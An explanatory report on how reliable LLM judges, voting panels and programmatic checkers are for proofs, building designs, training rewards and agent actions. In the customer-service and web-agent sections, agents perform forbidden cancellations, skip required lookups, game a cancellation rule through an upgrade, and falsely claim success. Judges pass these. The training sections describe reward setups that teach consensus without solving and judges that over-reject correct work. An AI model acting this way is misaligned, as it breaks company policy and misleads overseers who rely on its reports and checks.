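By the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), a majority vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, provided that voters err independently and each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single voter. For example, nine independent judges who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 27% of the time.

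The theorem implies that taking a majority vote of independent verdicts makes a judge worse at rejecting flawed proofs if it accepts more than half of them. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of valid proofs and 60% of flawed ones, which is close to Claude Opus 4.8's record on the hard proofs. Its balanced accuracy is 67.5%, but it is right on only 40% of flawed proofs, so a majority of nine independent verdicts would accept 73% of them instead of 60%.

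Now suppose the judges share some of their errors. Out of 100 proofs, 10 contain a subtle flaw that fools every judge. On the other 90, each judge is right with probability 8/9, independently of the others. Each judge still gets 80 of the 100 right on average, but a majority vote is right much less often than it would be if all the errors were independent.

| Judges | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared errors |
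|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

Adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above 90%. The shared errors also make agreement much weaker evidence. If errors were independent, a unanimous verdict from nine judges would be wrong about once in 262,000 times. With the shared errors, all nine are wrong on 10% of proofs and all nine are right on about 31%, so about a quarter of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

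The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. In the example, two judges are both wrong on 10% + 90% × (1/9)² = 11.1% of proofs, compared with 0.2² = 4% if their errors were independent. Dividing the difference by 0.8 × 0.2 gives ρ = 0.44.

Averaging n independent verdicts divides their variance by n. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the panel has the same variance as a smaller number of independent judges:

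effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2.25 here. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't by itself predict how often the majority is right.

### How much real judges share

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best model beat the panel. When all nine models agreed,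 they were right 90.9% of the time. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models read a sentence differently from most people.

Newer and more accurate models can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each pair. On 400 pairs from one benchmark, the models were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 98%. On a second dataset, the majority vote scored 68.0%, below the models' average of 71%.

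Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but that more accurate models did too. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same for models from different companies (0.42) as for three Gemini models (0.40).

These panels answered questions about language or preference, but proof judges behave similarly. Grayzel combined three inexpensive models to judge 1,000 Olympiad proofs. Human graders had passed 341 of them and failed 659. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

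| Judge or rule | Failed proofs accepted (of 659) | Passed proofs rejected (of 341) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 16 |
| Majority of the three | 107 | 30 |
| Accept only if all three accept | 45 | 76 |

Majority voting produced more errors in total than DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone. Requiring all three judges to accept gave the fewest false acceptances, 45, but there would have been only about 3 if their errors had been independent. Part of the excess comes from the marking scale, because human graders had given 32 of those 45 proofs a 4 or 5, just below the pass mark of 6, while the judges' instructions allowed only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

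Requiring unanimous acceptance suits an overseer who cares most about false acceptances, but each added vote raises the chance of rejecting a sound proof. Suppose a judge's runs are independent and each has a 50% chance of missing a particular flaw. Eight runs would all miss it only 0.4% of the time. If each run also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, that proof has a 66% chance of passing all eight.

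Voting also discards correct answers when only a minority gives them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For many formal objectives, an overseer can do better than counting votes, because one confirmed witness, such as a blocking pair, is enough to decide the verdict regardless of how many votes oppose it.

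### Narrower questions

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduced IneqMath, a benchmark of Olympiad-level inequality problems. They first had a single model judge each solution as a whole, but its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 development examples. They then replaced it with five specialised judges and required each solution to pass all of them.

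The table gives each judge's accuracy and F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's picks that are right) and recall (the share of the right cases that the judge picks).

| What the judge checks | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer matches the known one | 100% | 1.00 |
| Whether the solution generalises from a few examples | 91% | 0.91 |
| Whether steps are missing or unjustified | 96% | 0.96 |
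| Whether it uses rough decimals where exact values are needed | 96% | 0.96 |
| Whether the arithmetic is right | 71% | 0.80 |

The five judges have an average F1 of 0.93, but two of them work differently from the others. The answer judge has an answer key, and the arithmetic judge extracts calculations and turns them into Python code, so it isn't purely verbal. The arithmetic judge still has the lowest score. The code does the calculations it is given correctly, but the model has to find the right ones and copy them accurately.

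The 0.93 is also not the score of the combined verdict. If the five judges' errors were independent, all five would be right on only about 60% of solutions, although the combined verdict can be right even when one judge is wrong. With 80 examples, an observed accuracy of 91% is compatible with a true rate between about 83% and 96%.

Naik and colleagues read the small models' mistakes and found out why a general question fails. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed argument in its own words and then approved it. Other times it invented the missing part of the proof and credited the author with it. One of their specialised prompts uses this second habit by asking the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed any repairs.

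The final system makes 12 calls and accepts a proof if at least 8 of them do. Five calls use a general prompt, and the other seven each use a different one, such as a check that every theorem's conditions hold. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and its rate of matching verdicts from 76.8% to 92.0%. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt gave about the same result as the general prompt. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the mixture, evidently because different prompts produced errors that overlapped less. However, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the system accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in another dataset, compared with 5% for a single call to GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

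Another approach is to check a proof in parts. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. Separate calls then checked whether each module's conclusion followed, assuming the earlier modules were proved.

In one of the paper's examples, an early lemma in a proof established that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step relied on the stronger claim that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the lemma but not the stronger claim. The two statements are easy to confuse in a long proof, but the module put them side by side and the judge detected the difference.

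On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, this method found considerably more of the errors than a judge that read each paper whole. On competition proofs, both methods found about 90% of the errors, but this method raised fewer false alarms. It depends on faithful rewriting, because if the model corrects a faulty step while copying it, the judge won't see the fault. Running many small checks also creates more opportunities for false alarms, so Barkallah and colleagues add another model call to decide which reported problems are serious.

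Some formal objectives are easier than others to split into separate checks. An overseer could check a matching of 50 doctors for stability with 50 questions, one per doctor, which together would cover every possible blocking pair. Pareto optimality is harder to split this way. Suppose Ann has tea and wants coffee, Ben has coffee and wants juice, and Cal has juice and wants tea, and each likes the remaining drink least. A judge that looked at each pair of people separately would correctly find that no two could both gain by swapping, but it would miss the three-way exchange that gives everyone their favourite.

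## What happens when the judge decides which answers are accepted?

Researchers usually measure a judge's error rates on a fixed test, where its verdicts don't affect the outputs it judges. In use, an agent may keep trying until the judge accepts something, and each try is another chance for a false acceptance. A developer may also train a model on the outputs the judge approved, which can teach the model to make the mistakes the judge misses. A fixed test measures neither effect, so it understates the harm from the judge's errors.

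### How many accepted answers are wrong

Let p be the share of candidate answers that are correct, a the judge's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate. Of all candidates, a share p(1 − r) are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)a are wrong and accepted. Therefore

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + p(1 − r))

If a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, it is right 92.5% of the time on a test with equal numbers of each. But if only 100 of 1,000 candidates are correct, the judge accepts 95 of those and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 49% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

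| Candidates that are correct | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 1% | 91% |

The same judge therefore does little harm on easy tasks but is nearly useless on very hard ones. When 10% of candidates are correct, eliminating false rejections would only lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 49% to 47%. Lowering that share to 5% would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 10% to about 0.6%.

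If an agent makes fresh attempts until the judge accepts one, the formula also gives the chance that the final answer is wrong, provided the rates stay the same across attempts. The judge still raises the chance that the final answer is right from 10% to 51%. But the agent can't solve some problems. If it makes 15 attempts at one of these and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will accept at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, whereas a sound checker would accept none.

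Training can also change the false acceptance rate. Suppose one wrong answer in ten has a flaw that the judge never notices, and the judge catches all other wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate on a fixed test is 10%. A model that learns to imitate the accepted answers will then produce about 51% correct answers and 49% with the hidden flaw. The judge will accept 97% of this new output, up from 18.5% before training. Its false acceptance rate will be 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed. The training would look very successful to anyone who tracked only the pass rate.

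### A building that only the judge thinks is safe

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) tests what happens when a language model takes over a verdict from a program. The task is to design concrete buildings that meet official limits for earthquakes and wind. The design loop has four steps:

1. A language model reads the brief and picks a starting layout, such as whether to include a core (a stiff concrete shaft) or extra walls.
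2. A search program tests the thickest allowed column, 2.5 m wide. If that passes, the program looks for the thinnest column that also passes, in steps of 5 cm.
3. If even the thickest column fails, the language model sees which limits the design broke and makes one change, such as adding a core. The column search then starts again.
4. If three changes or 15 tests aren't enough, the system reports that it has found no valid design.

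Normally, a physics engine decides what passes. It calculates how the building responds to gravity, wind and earthquakes, and returns a signed margin for each limit:

margin = (limit − calculated value) / limit

If floors are allowed to shift sideways by up to 20 mm and the engine calculates 18 mm, the margin is +0.10. At 21 mm, it is −0.05. For limits that set a minimum, the sign reverses. A design passes only if its smallest margin is zero or more, so being very stiff can't make up for twisting too much.

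Jiang and colleagues then had a language model give the verdict and kept everything else the same. They ran each of 60 buildings three times, making 180 attempts. The judge received the brief, the limits and the design's dimensions. The physics engine scored every final design.

| Who gives the verdict | Designs passed | Designs that complied | Passed designs that didn't comply | Seconds per attempt |
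|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | 77.78% | 77.78% | 0% | 111 |
| The model that proposes the changes | 49.44% | 20.56% | 58.43% | 238 |
| A stronger model | 40.00% | 17.22% | 56.94% | 343 |

With the first judge, the loop passed 89 designs, of which 52 broke at least one limit. It also found far fewer good designs, 37 compared with 140 for the physics engine. Part of the reason is that the judge often misidentified what was wrong, and 44% of the evaluations went on misdirected repairs. The stronger judge did no better. (The engine's 0% is true by definition, since the same engine did the scoring.)

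The 58.43% is the share of accepted designs that were wrong, which the formula above calculates. It is not the judge's false acceptance rate and could be much higher, as the column search helps to explain. Suppose the thinnest column that works is 1.00 m. The search tries 1.40 m, which passes, and then 0.85 m, which is too thin. If the judge accepts 0.85 m, the search is then limited to that size and thinner ones, so a single false acceptance stops it from reaching a column that works. If the judge instead wrongly rejects 1.40 m, the search moves to thicker columns, and the building complies but uses more concrete than it needs.

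This judge saw no simulator output, and nobody can work out how a tall building sways in an earthquake just by reading its dimensions and thinking. With the calculated values, the judge would only have had to compare each one with its limit. The result therefore shows the danger of asking for a verdict without the necessary facts, but provides little evidence about how well a model checks limits when it has those facts.

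Another part of the study suggests that the missing facts mattered a great deal. Four coding agents, running on the same model as the first judge, could call the physics engine but decided which design to submit. They produced a compliant design in 74% to 84% of attempts, compared with 91% for the original loop. These figures come from a larger and somewhat easier set of 130 buildings. Results varied widely with the model. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the agents succeeded in 14% to 66% of attempts, partly because many runs timed out, while the loop succeeded in 77%. With GLM 5.2 Fast, three of the four agents beat the loop.

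The swap used only one design model and two judges, and its 60 buildings were harder than average. Jiang and colleagues also didn't apply the further checks from their main run to the judge-approved designs.

Those further checks show that selection can cause problems even when the verdicts are exact. In the main run, 91.28% of attempts passed the physics engine, but only 35.64% also passed a simulation with a recorded earthquake, another with varying wind, and a rule that the clear gap between columns must be at least four times the beam's depth. To strengthen a building, the search thickens its columns first, which narrows the gap, and the design template makes the beams deeper at the same time. With columns spaced 6 m apart and standard beams, any column thicker than about 1.43 m breaks the rule.

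When Jiang and colleagues added the beam rule to the loop, the share of designs passing the engine's checks fell to 61.54%, but the share passing every check rose to 45.38%. The engine had applied its limits correctly, but the specification had lacked the beam rule, and the search had favoured designs that broke it.

### When rejecting is the worse mistake

In the column search, a false acceptance does more damage than a false rejection, but the opposite is true when a judge decides which partial answers to abandon. For example, a program might build an exam timetable one exam at a time and undo its last choice whenever it gets stuck. A judge could save it time by recognising early that a partial timetable can't be completed, which makes it a dead branch of the search. A partial timetable that can still be completed is a live branch.

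In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm each mistake does on solvable logical formulas with 50 variables. An exact solver judged each branch live or dead, and the researchers flipped some of its verdicts at random.

| Error rate | Solved when live branches are wrongly discarded | Solved when dead branches are wrongly kept |
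|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 100% |
| 30% | 17.4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

Discarding a live branch is permanent, so the risk compounds, just as small errors do over a long list of comparisons. With a 10% error rate, a route to a solution that passes through 20 branches has only a 12% chance of surviving. The search did much better than that because a formula often has several routes to a solution, but its success rate still fell sharply as the error rate rose.

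Keeping a dead branch only wastes time, because the search explores it, reaches a contradiction and backtracks. The wasted work can't exceed the size of the dead branches, but they can be large enough to matter if there is a deadline.

Without any early verdicts, the search solved 50.8% of the formulas. Verdicts that discarded 20% of live branches therefore barely helped, and those that discarded 30% did serious harm. Phua and colleagues introduced these errors artificially, so the figures don't measure how often a language model would make them. The pattern also held when the errors came in clusters, as a real judge's errors might.

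False acceptances are harmless here because exact software still catches every contradiction before the search finishes, so the judge should abandon a branch only when it is very sure. If the judge also had to approve the finished timetable, it would need to be strict then, because no later check would catch a mistake.

### Rewarding only what a program can prove

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a judge assigns the rewards, its mistakes affect what the model writes later. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal proof instead of a judge to train a model on maths problems without an answer key.

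The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer is the one the system tries to prove. One language model translates the claim that this answer is correct into Lean, another checks the translation, and a third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

One of their problems asks for the largest value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72. The proposed answer, 1152, is correct. A model judge got the check wrong by assuming that x and y were equal, which they aren't at the maximum. The Lean proof first gives a witness, x = 8 and y = 6, which produces 1152, and then shows that nothing can be larger. The three quantities 3x, 4y and 72 − 3x − 4y add up to 72, so their product is at most 24³ = 13,824. That product is 12 times the expression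 in the problem, so the expression is at most 13,824 / 12 = 1152.

If the system finds no proof, the answer may still be correct, so it uses a fallback. It gives the most common answer a slight penalty and scores the other answers by how often each occurs among the remaining solutions. Suppose four solutions give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third. The rewards are about −0.003 for each of the four, +0.086 for each of the three and −0.248 for the last. They add up to zero, so the model keeps learning without treating an unproved majority as correct.

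Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way and compared them with models trained on the verdicts of a much larger judge model, Qwen2.5-72B. Across five maths benchmarks, the proof-based models scored 3.45 to 4.00 percentage points higher on a single try. The gain was smaller when averaged over repeated tries, at about 1.5 to 3.1 points (calculated from the published scores for each benchmark).

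On the training problems, 15.5% of the answers that the Lean system accepted were wrong, compared with 24.1% for the judge. The Lean system also accepted fewer of the correct answers, 88.0% compared with the judge's 96.1%. Lean does not accept invalid proofs, so the Lean system's false acceptances come from translation, when a correct proof establishes something different from what the problem asked. Early in training, the proofs added about 200 seconds to each 100-second training step, while the judge added about 80. Saved results reduced the added time later on.

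The gain depends on more than the proofs. When Chen and colleagues kept the proofs but gave no reward after a failed proof, two of the three models scored slightly below their judge-trained versions on the full set of nine benchmarks. They didn't test the judge with the same fallback, so this comparison isolates the verdict's effect less cleanly than the building experiment does.

Another variant rewarded the most common answer even if a proof failed. After training, two of the three models scored 0% on problems from the AIME, a difficult maths competition, although both had solved a few before. The reward had taught them to agree on an answer without solving the problem.

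### When a model's verdict is good enough

Some uses of a judge's verdicts turn out better. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, using 70,000 solutions from another model in each run and varying how they chose them. The model trained on solutions that passed demanding unit tests (small programs that run the code and check its results) scored about 3 points higher than one trained on solutions chosen with simple tests.

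They then dropped the tests and asked GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick a correct solution for each problem by reading the code. The resulting models did about as well as those produced with the demanding tests and better than those produced with the simple ones, so a model's judgment was a reasonable substitute for running the code for this purpose.

However, the solutions chosen by each judge overlapped by only about 33% with those chosen using the demanding tests. The tests were not a sound checker either, since a language model had written them and they often missed important cases.

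Training by imitation also seems to work almost as well when many of the examples are wrong. In another experiment, Gureja and colleagues used 41,000 problems to train one model on solutions that passed 85% of their tests on average, and another on solutions that passed only 5%. The first model scored just 3 points higher. If replacing mostly working code with mostly broken code lowers the score so little, even a large difference in accuracy between two filters might barely change the final model's score.

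When the researchers required solutions to pass more tests, they lost many of the harder problems, which are especially useful for training. Accepting solutions that passed only 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring 100%.

The study also avoids the feedback that makes rewards risky, because the solutions came from a model that wasn't rewarded for answers the judge accepted. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning. Their result supports using a judge to filter a large training set once. It is much less reassuring for someone approving a single building, because one false acceptance can't be averaged out over thousands of other examples.

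## Do programs judge agents' actions better, and where do they fail?

When an agent books a flight or edits a file, it changes data that a programmatic checker can read directly. A model judge usually reads a record of the work instead, such as a transcript or screenshots. On desktop and customer-service tasks, checkers have matched human verdicts more often than model judges have. However, the checkers had some help in those comparisons, and they also make mistakes.

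### Screenshots and the data behind them

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including spreadsheets, browsers and 3D modelling software. Each application has a model-written checker that reads saved files, databases or the application's own interfaces. Tasks have about seven items to check on average, such as whether a certain cell contains a bold header.

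Human annotators, the coded checker and a model judge then scored the same finished attempts at 120 tasks. The checker and the judge used the same lists. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could request more screenshots.

| | Items matching the human verdict | Tasks matching the human verdict |
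|---|---|---|
| Coded checker | 97.3% | 113 of 120 (94%) |
| Model judge | 92.2% | 95 of 120 (79%) |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because a task passes only if every item on its list does.

Many important errors are hard to see in a screenshot. In one example from Wei and colleagues, an agent has to type "alpha" in one cell and "beta" in the next, but it types both words in the first cell. The right and wrong versions look almost the same in a screenshot, differing by little more than the position of a thin grid line. But in the file, one cell contains "alpha beta" and the next is empty. An agent can also format the wrong selection, or edit a field in a panel that is mostly hidden. In a terminal, the error message may have scrolled out of view, and no screenshot can show that an output file is missing.

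The result of the comparison therefore depends on the evidence the judge was given as well as on its judgement. It doesn't show how well the judge would have done if it had been given the spreadsheet's contents as text.

The conditions also favoured the checker, because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check. In a diagram, for example, code may find an arrow but fail to determine which boxes it visibly connects.

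They had also debugged the checkers with a model's help. After an agent attempted 450 simple tasks, a model judged its work and disagreed with the checkers on at least one item in 159 tasks. The checker was wrong in 76 of those tasks, and an automated repair process fixed 68 of them. Before these repairs, the checkers matched the human verdicts on about 85% of the 120 comparison tasks, much closer to the judge's 79%.

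One of the faults involved darktable, a photo application. The agent had correctly tagged three images, but the checker searched for the tag in the wrong database file. It treated the resulting error as proof that the tag didn't exist and marked four of the task's ten items as failed.

### Forbidden changes in customer service

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. The agent can look up and change database records. The benchmark stores the correct final state of the database for each task, so a program can score the agent by comparing the database's actual final state with the correct one (state-based scoring).

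In one case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. A model judge passes the agent, while state-based scoring fails it because the reservation should still exist.

Im ran 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks with two agent models and four arrangements of safety checks, three times each, producing 2,160 conversations. GPT-4.1-mini judged each conversation from a transcript that included the agent's database calls, but it did not see the policy or the correct final state. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts agreed with state-based scoring only 56.2% of the time.

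In almost all the disagreements, the judge passed an episode that state-based scoring failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that state-based scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that state-based scoring passed. Overall, the judge passed about 96% of episodes. Passing every episode would have matched state-based scoring 53.4% of the time, almost as often as the judge did. The judge's high agreement with itself is also less impressive than it looks, because random verdicts with a 96% pass rate would match each other about 92% of the time.

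State-based scoring can be wrong too, so two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any automated verdict. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and was right to change the data or leave them alone. Their labels confirmed 11 forbidden writes, which are database changes the agent should not have made.

The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy in its prompt. These transcripts had been shortened, so Im repeated the test with complete ones. The judge then passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it. The table compares this judge and two stronger ones, all given complete transcripts, with two methods that don't use a model.

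| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changing data caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Rule: write expected or not, write made or not | 0 | 24 | 2 |
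| State-based scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The 53 wrong decisions include the 11 forbidden writes and cases where the agent failed to make a necessary change or made the wrong one. Im chose the 120 episodes partly for their patterns of disagreement, so these counts don't show how often each error would occur in ordinary use.

The rule is very simple. It passes an episode if the agent made a write when the task called for one and made none otherwise. It caught all 11 forbidden writes without using a model.

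That result is partly true by definition. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if humans had labeled the decision wrong and the benchmark's answer key called for no write, so the rule was bound to flag every one. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule caught fewer than half of them. In most of the cases it missed, the task called for a write, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

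The rule also depends on gold information, which comes from the answer key the benchmark's designers prepared. A deployed service has no such key. Im suggests that a company could specify whether each type of request should lead to a write. That wouldn't be enough for cancellations, because the policy allows some and forbids others depending on details such as the fare and the timing. Someone would first have to apply the policy to each case, which is most of what the judge is meant to do.

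GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, did use the policy. It caught every forbidden write, but it also marked 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct as failures. An airline that used it to approve actions would block most of its agents' correct work.

Some of those 40 verdicts may reflect a stricter standard rather than a mistake. The annotators had agreed to call an episode compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes on the way. A judge with the full policy might count those mistakes against the agent. People also found compliance hard to judge. The two annotators agreed on it in 65% of episodes at first, and in 74% after they clarified the criterion.

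It was easier to determine whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 episodes and found that state-based scoring agreed with the human labels on this question 82% of the time, compared with 77% for the rule, 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy and 60% for GPT-4.1-mini. The difference between the rule and GPT-5.6 Sol is within the margin of error. All three judges were OpenAI models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

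### What the judge gets to see

Im also tested whether a model could stop forbidden writes before they happened. GPT-4.1-mini reviewed each proposed write against the policy, and in the strictest arrangement, repeated rejections blocked the write. The reviews didn't significantly reduce forbidden writes, and in two retail episodes that Im examined closely, they prevented legitimate changes.

In both cases, the software that prepared the evidence was at fault. To save space, it gave the reviewing model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a database result. The model rejected a permitted change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. In the other, the evidence was too long, so the software cut it from 20 messages to 8 and removed the part where the customer proved their identity.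 Im didn't measure how often this happened, but 59% of the database results in the retail tasks were longer than 800 characters.

More evidence doesn't always help, though. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared model judges with experts on 1,302 attempts by web agents at tasks such as shopping and posting on forums. They gave one judge, based on GPT-4o mini, different views of the final web page.

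| View of the final page | Passed attempts that had succeeded | Successful attempts that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Text outline of the page | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The judge's passes were almost as reliable without a view of the final page as with one, which suggests that it relied heavily on the agent's own account of its actions.

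An agent's account of its actions can be wrong. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one. A GPT-4o judge without the screenshot accepted this claim. In another task, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then claimed to have succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its explanation. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but any judge that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled in this way.

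Sometimes the record lacks the fact that determines whether an action was allowed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes agents that share documents at a user's request. Whether sharing is allowed can depend on who the recipient is and what the document is for, and the agent may see neither. A judge that reads the same record can't recover these facts by reasoning better. A program could check them, but only if the organisation has stored them as data.

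### The right result by the wrong route

A program checks only what its specification covers. One that correctly compares the final database with the expected one can still pass an agent that broke the company's policy, because the policy also covers how the agent reaches the result, which the final database may not show. For example, looking up a record doesn't change it, so an agent that skips a required lookup can leave the same database as one that follows the policy.

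*Soteria* (2026) describes an airline task from tau2-bench in which a customer asks to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled both. It never checked whether the customer had already taken any of the flights, although the policy required it to. The benchmark gave the agent full credit because the final database matched the expected one.

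*Soteria* also counts the upgrade as a violation. But an upgrade changes the database, so the match suggests that the benchmark's own solution includes an upgrade and that its designers interpreted the policy differently. The benchmark would not detect the missing lookup under either interpretation.

Such lapses are common. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in episodes that passed the benchmark's scoring, a standard agent made 25.4% of its successful writes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks without first doing a lookup that the policy required. Im cites another study of the airline tasks, by Rabinovich and colleagues, which reported hidden violations in 8% to 17% of writes.

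*MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow written procedures, also found that agents mostly fail by leaving out required steps rather than by doing them in the wrong order. Missing calls accounted for 76% of the failures, and the most often skipped calls were nearly all lookups, such as checking the stock or a flight's status. Lookups don't change the database, so comparing final databases can't detect the most frequent kind of violation.

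A program can detect it by reading the log of the agent's calls, which is how *PolicyGuide* obtained its figures. Inspecting the write alone isn't enough, because a cancellation request may contain only a reservation number, which doesn't show whether the agent checked the fare or the customer agreed. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divided tau2-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup.

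The database software can also enforce some rules itself. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) contrasts two cancellation tools. An airline tool may check only that the reservation exists, so it will carry out a forbidden cancellation without an error. A retail tool that checks whether the order is still pending will block the cancellation if it isn't, leaving the data unchanged.

This may help explain a large difference in Im's results. Without the extra safety checks, agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline episodes but only 0.8% of retail episodes. Im attributes the difference to how few retail tasks require the agent to refuse a request. But Im counted only successful writes, so tools that block forbidden ones would also lower the rate.

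### Correct work that a program rejects

On the web tasks, Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' own scoring rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that experts judged successful. Of the attempts the rules passed, 83.8% were successful according to the experts. A GPT-4o judge given the text outline passed 83.1% of the successful attempts, but only 69.8% of its passes were correct. None of the 12 judges was correct in more than 70% of its passes.

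In one task, a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent might reply, "The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park." The rule marks this reply wrong because it accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

Both methods distort the agents' scores, in opposite directions. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in the study.

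| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The bias varies between agents, so a developer can't simply adjust for it. The rules and the judge both rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o well ahead.

The checkers in OpenComputer did much better than these rules. They read exact values from the application, whereas the Acadia rule compares free text with one approved wording. Wei and colleagues had also fixed many faults in their checkers before the final comparison. We therefore can't infer much about a checker's reliability from the label "rule-based".

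### Faults in reading the output

A program may also test the right property on the wrong text. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked models to write short texts that obeyed up to 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or using an exact number of sentences. Programs checked every rule. The rules are formal objectives and most are simple to test, but the programs first had to find the answer in each model's output.

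An audit of an earlier version, which had 30 types of rule, found problems with 5,733 (about one in ten) of the 55,962 failures that the programs reported. Most of these came from comments that models added to their answers. For example, a model might write an essay without the letter "j", then add a note saying that it had avoided the letter "j". The program would count the note as part of the essay and fail the essay.

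The remedy was to have models put their final answer between two markers and to score only the text between them. But some models quoted the instruction about the markers before answering, and the program used the first pair of markers it found, so it scored the quotation instead of the answer. This affected at least 7,581 scored rows.

A model helped to find that fault. Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked small samples of answers that had narrowly failed, and human reviewers confirmed the problems it reported. It found three other kinds of fault:

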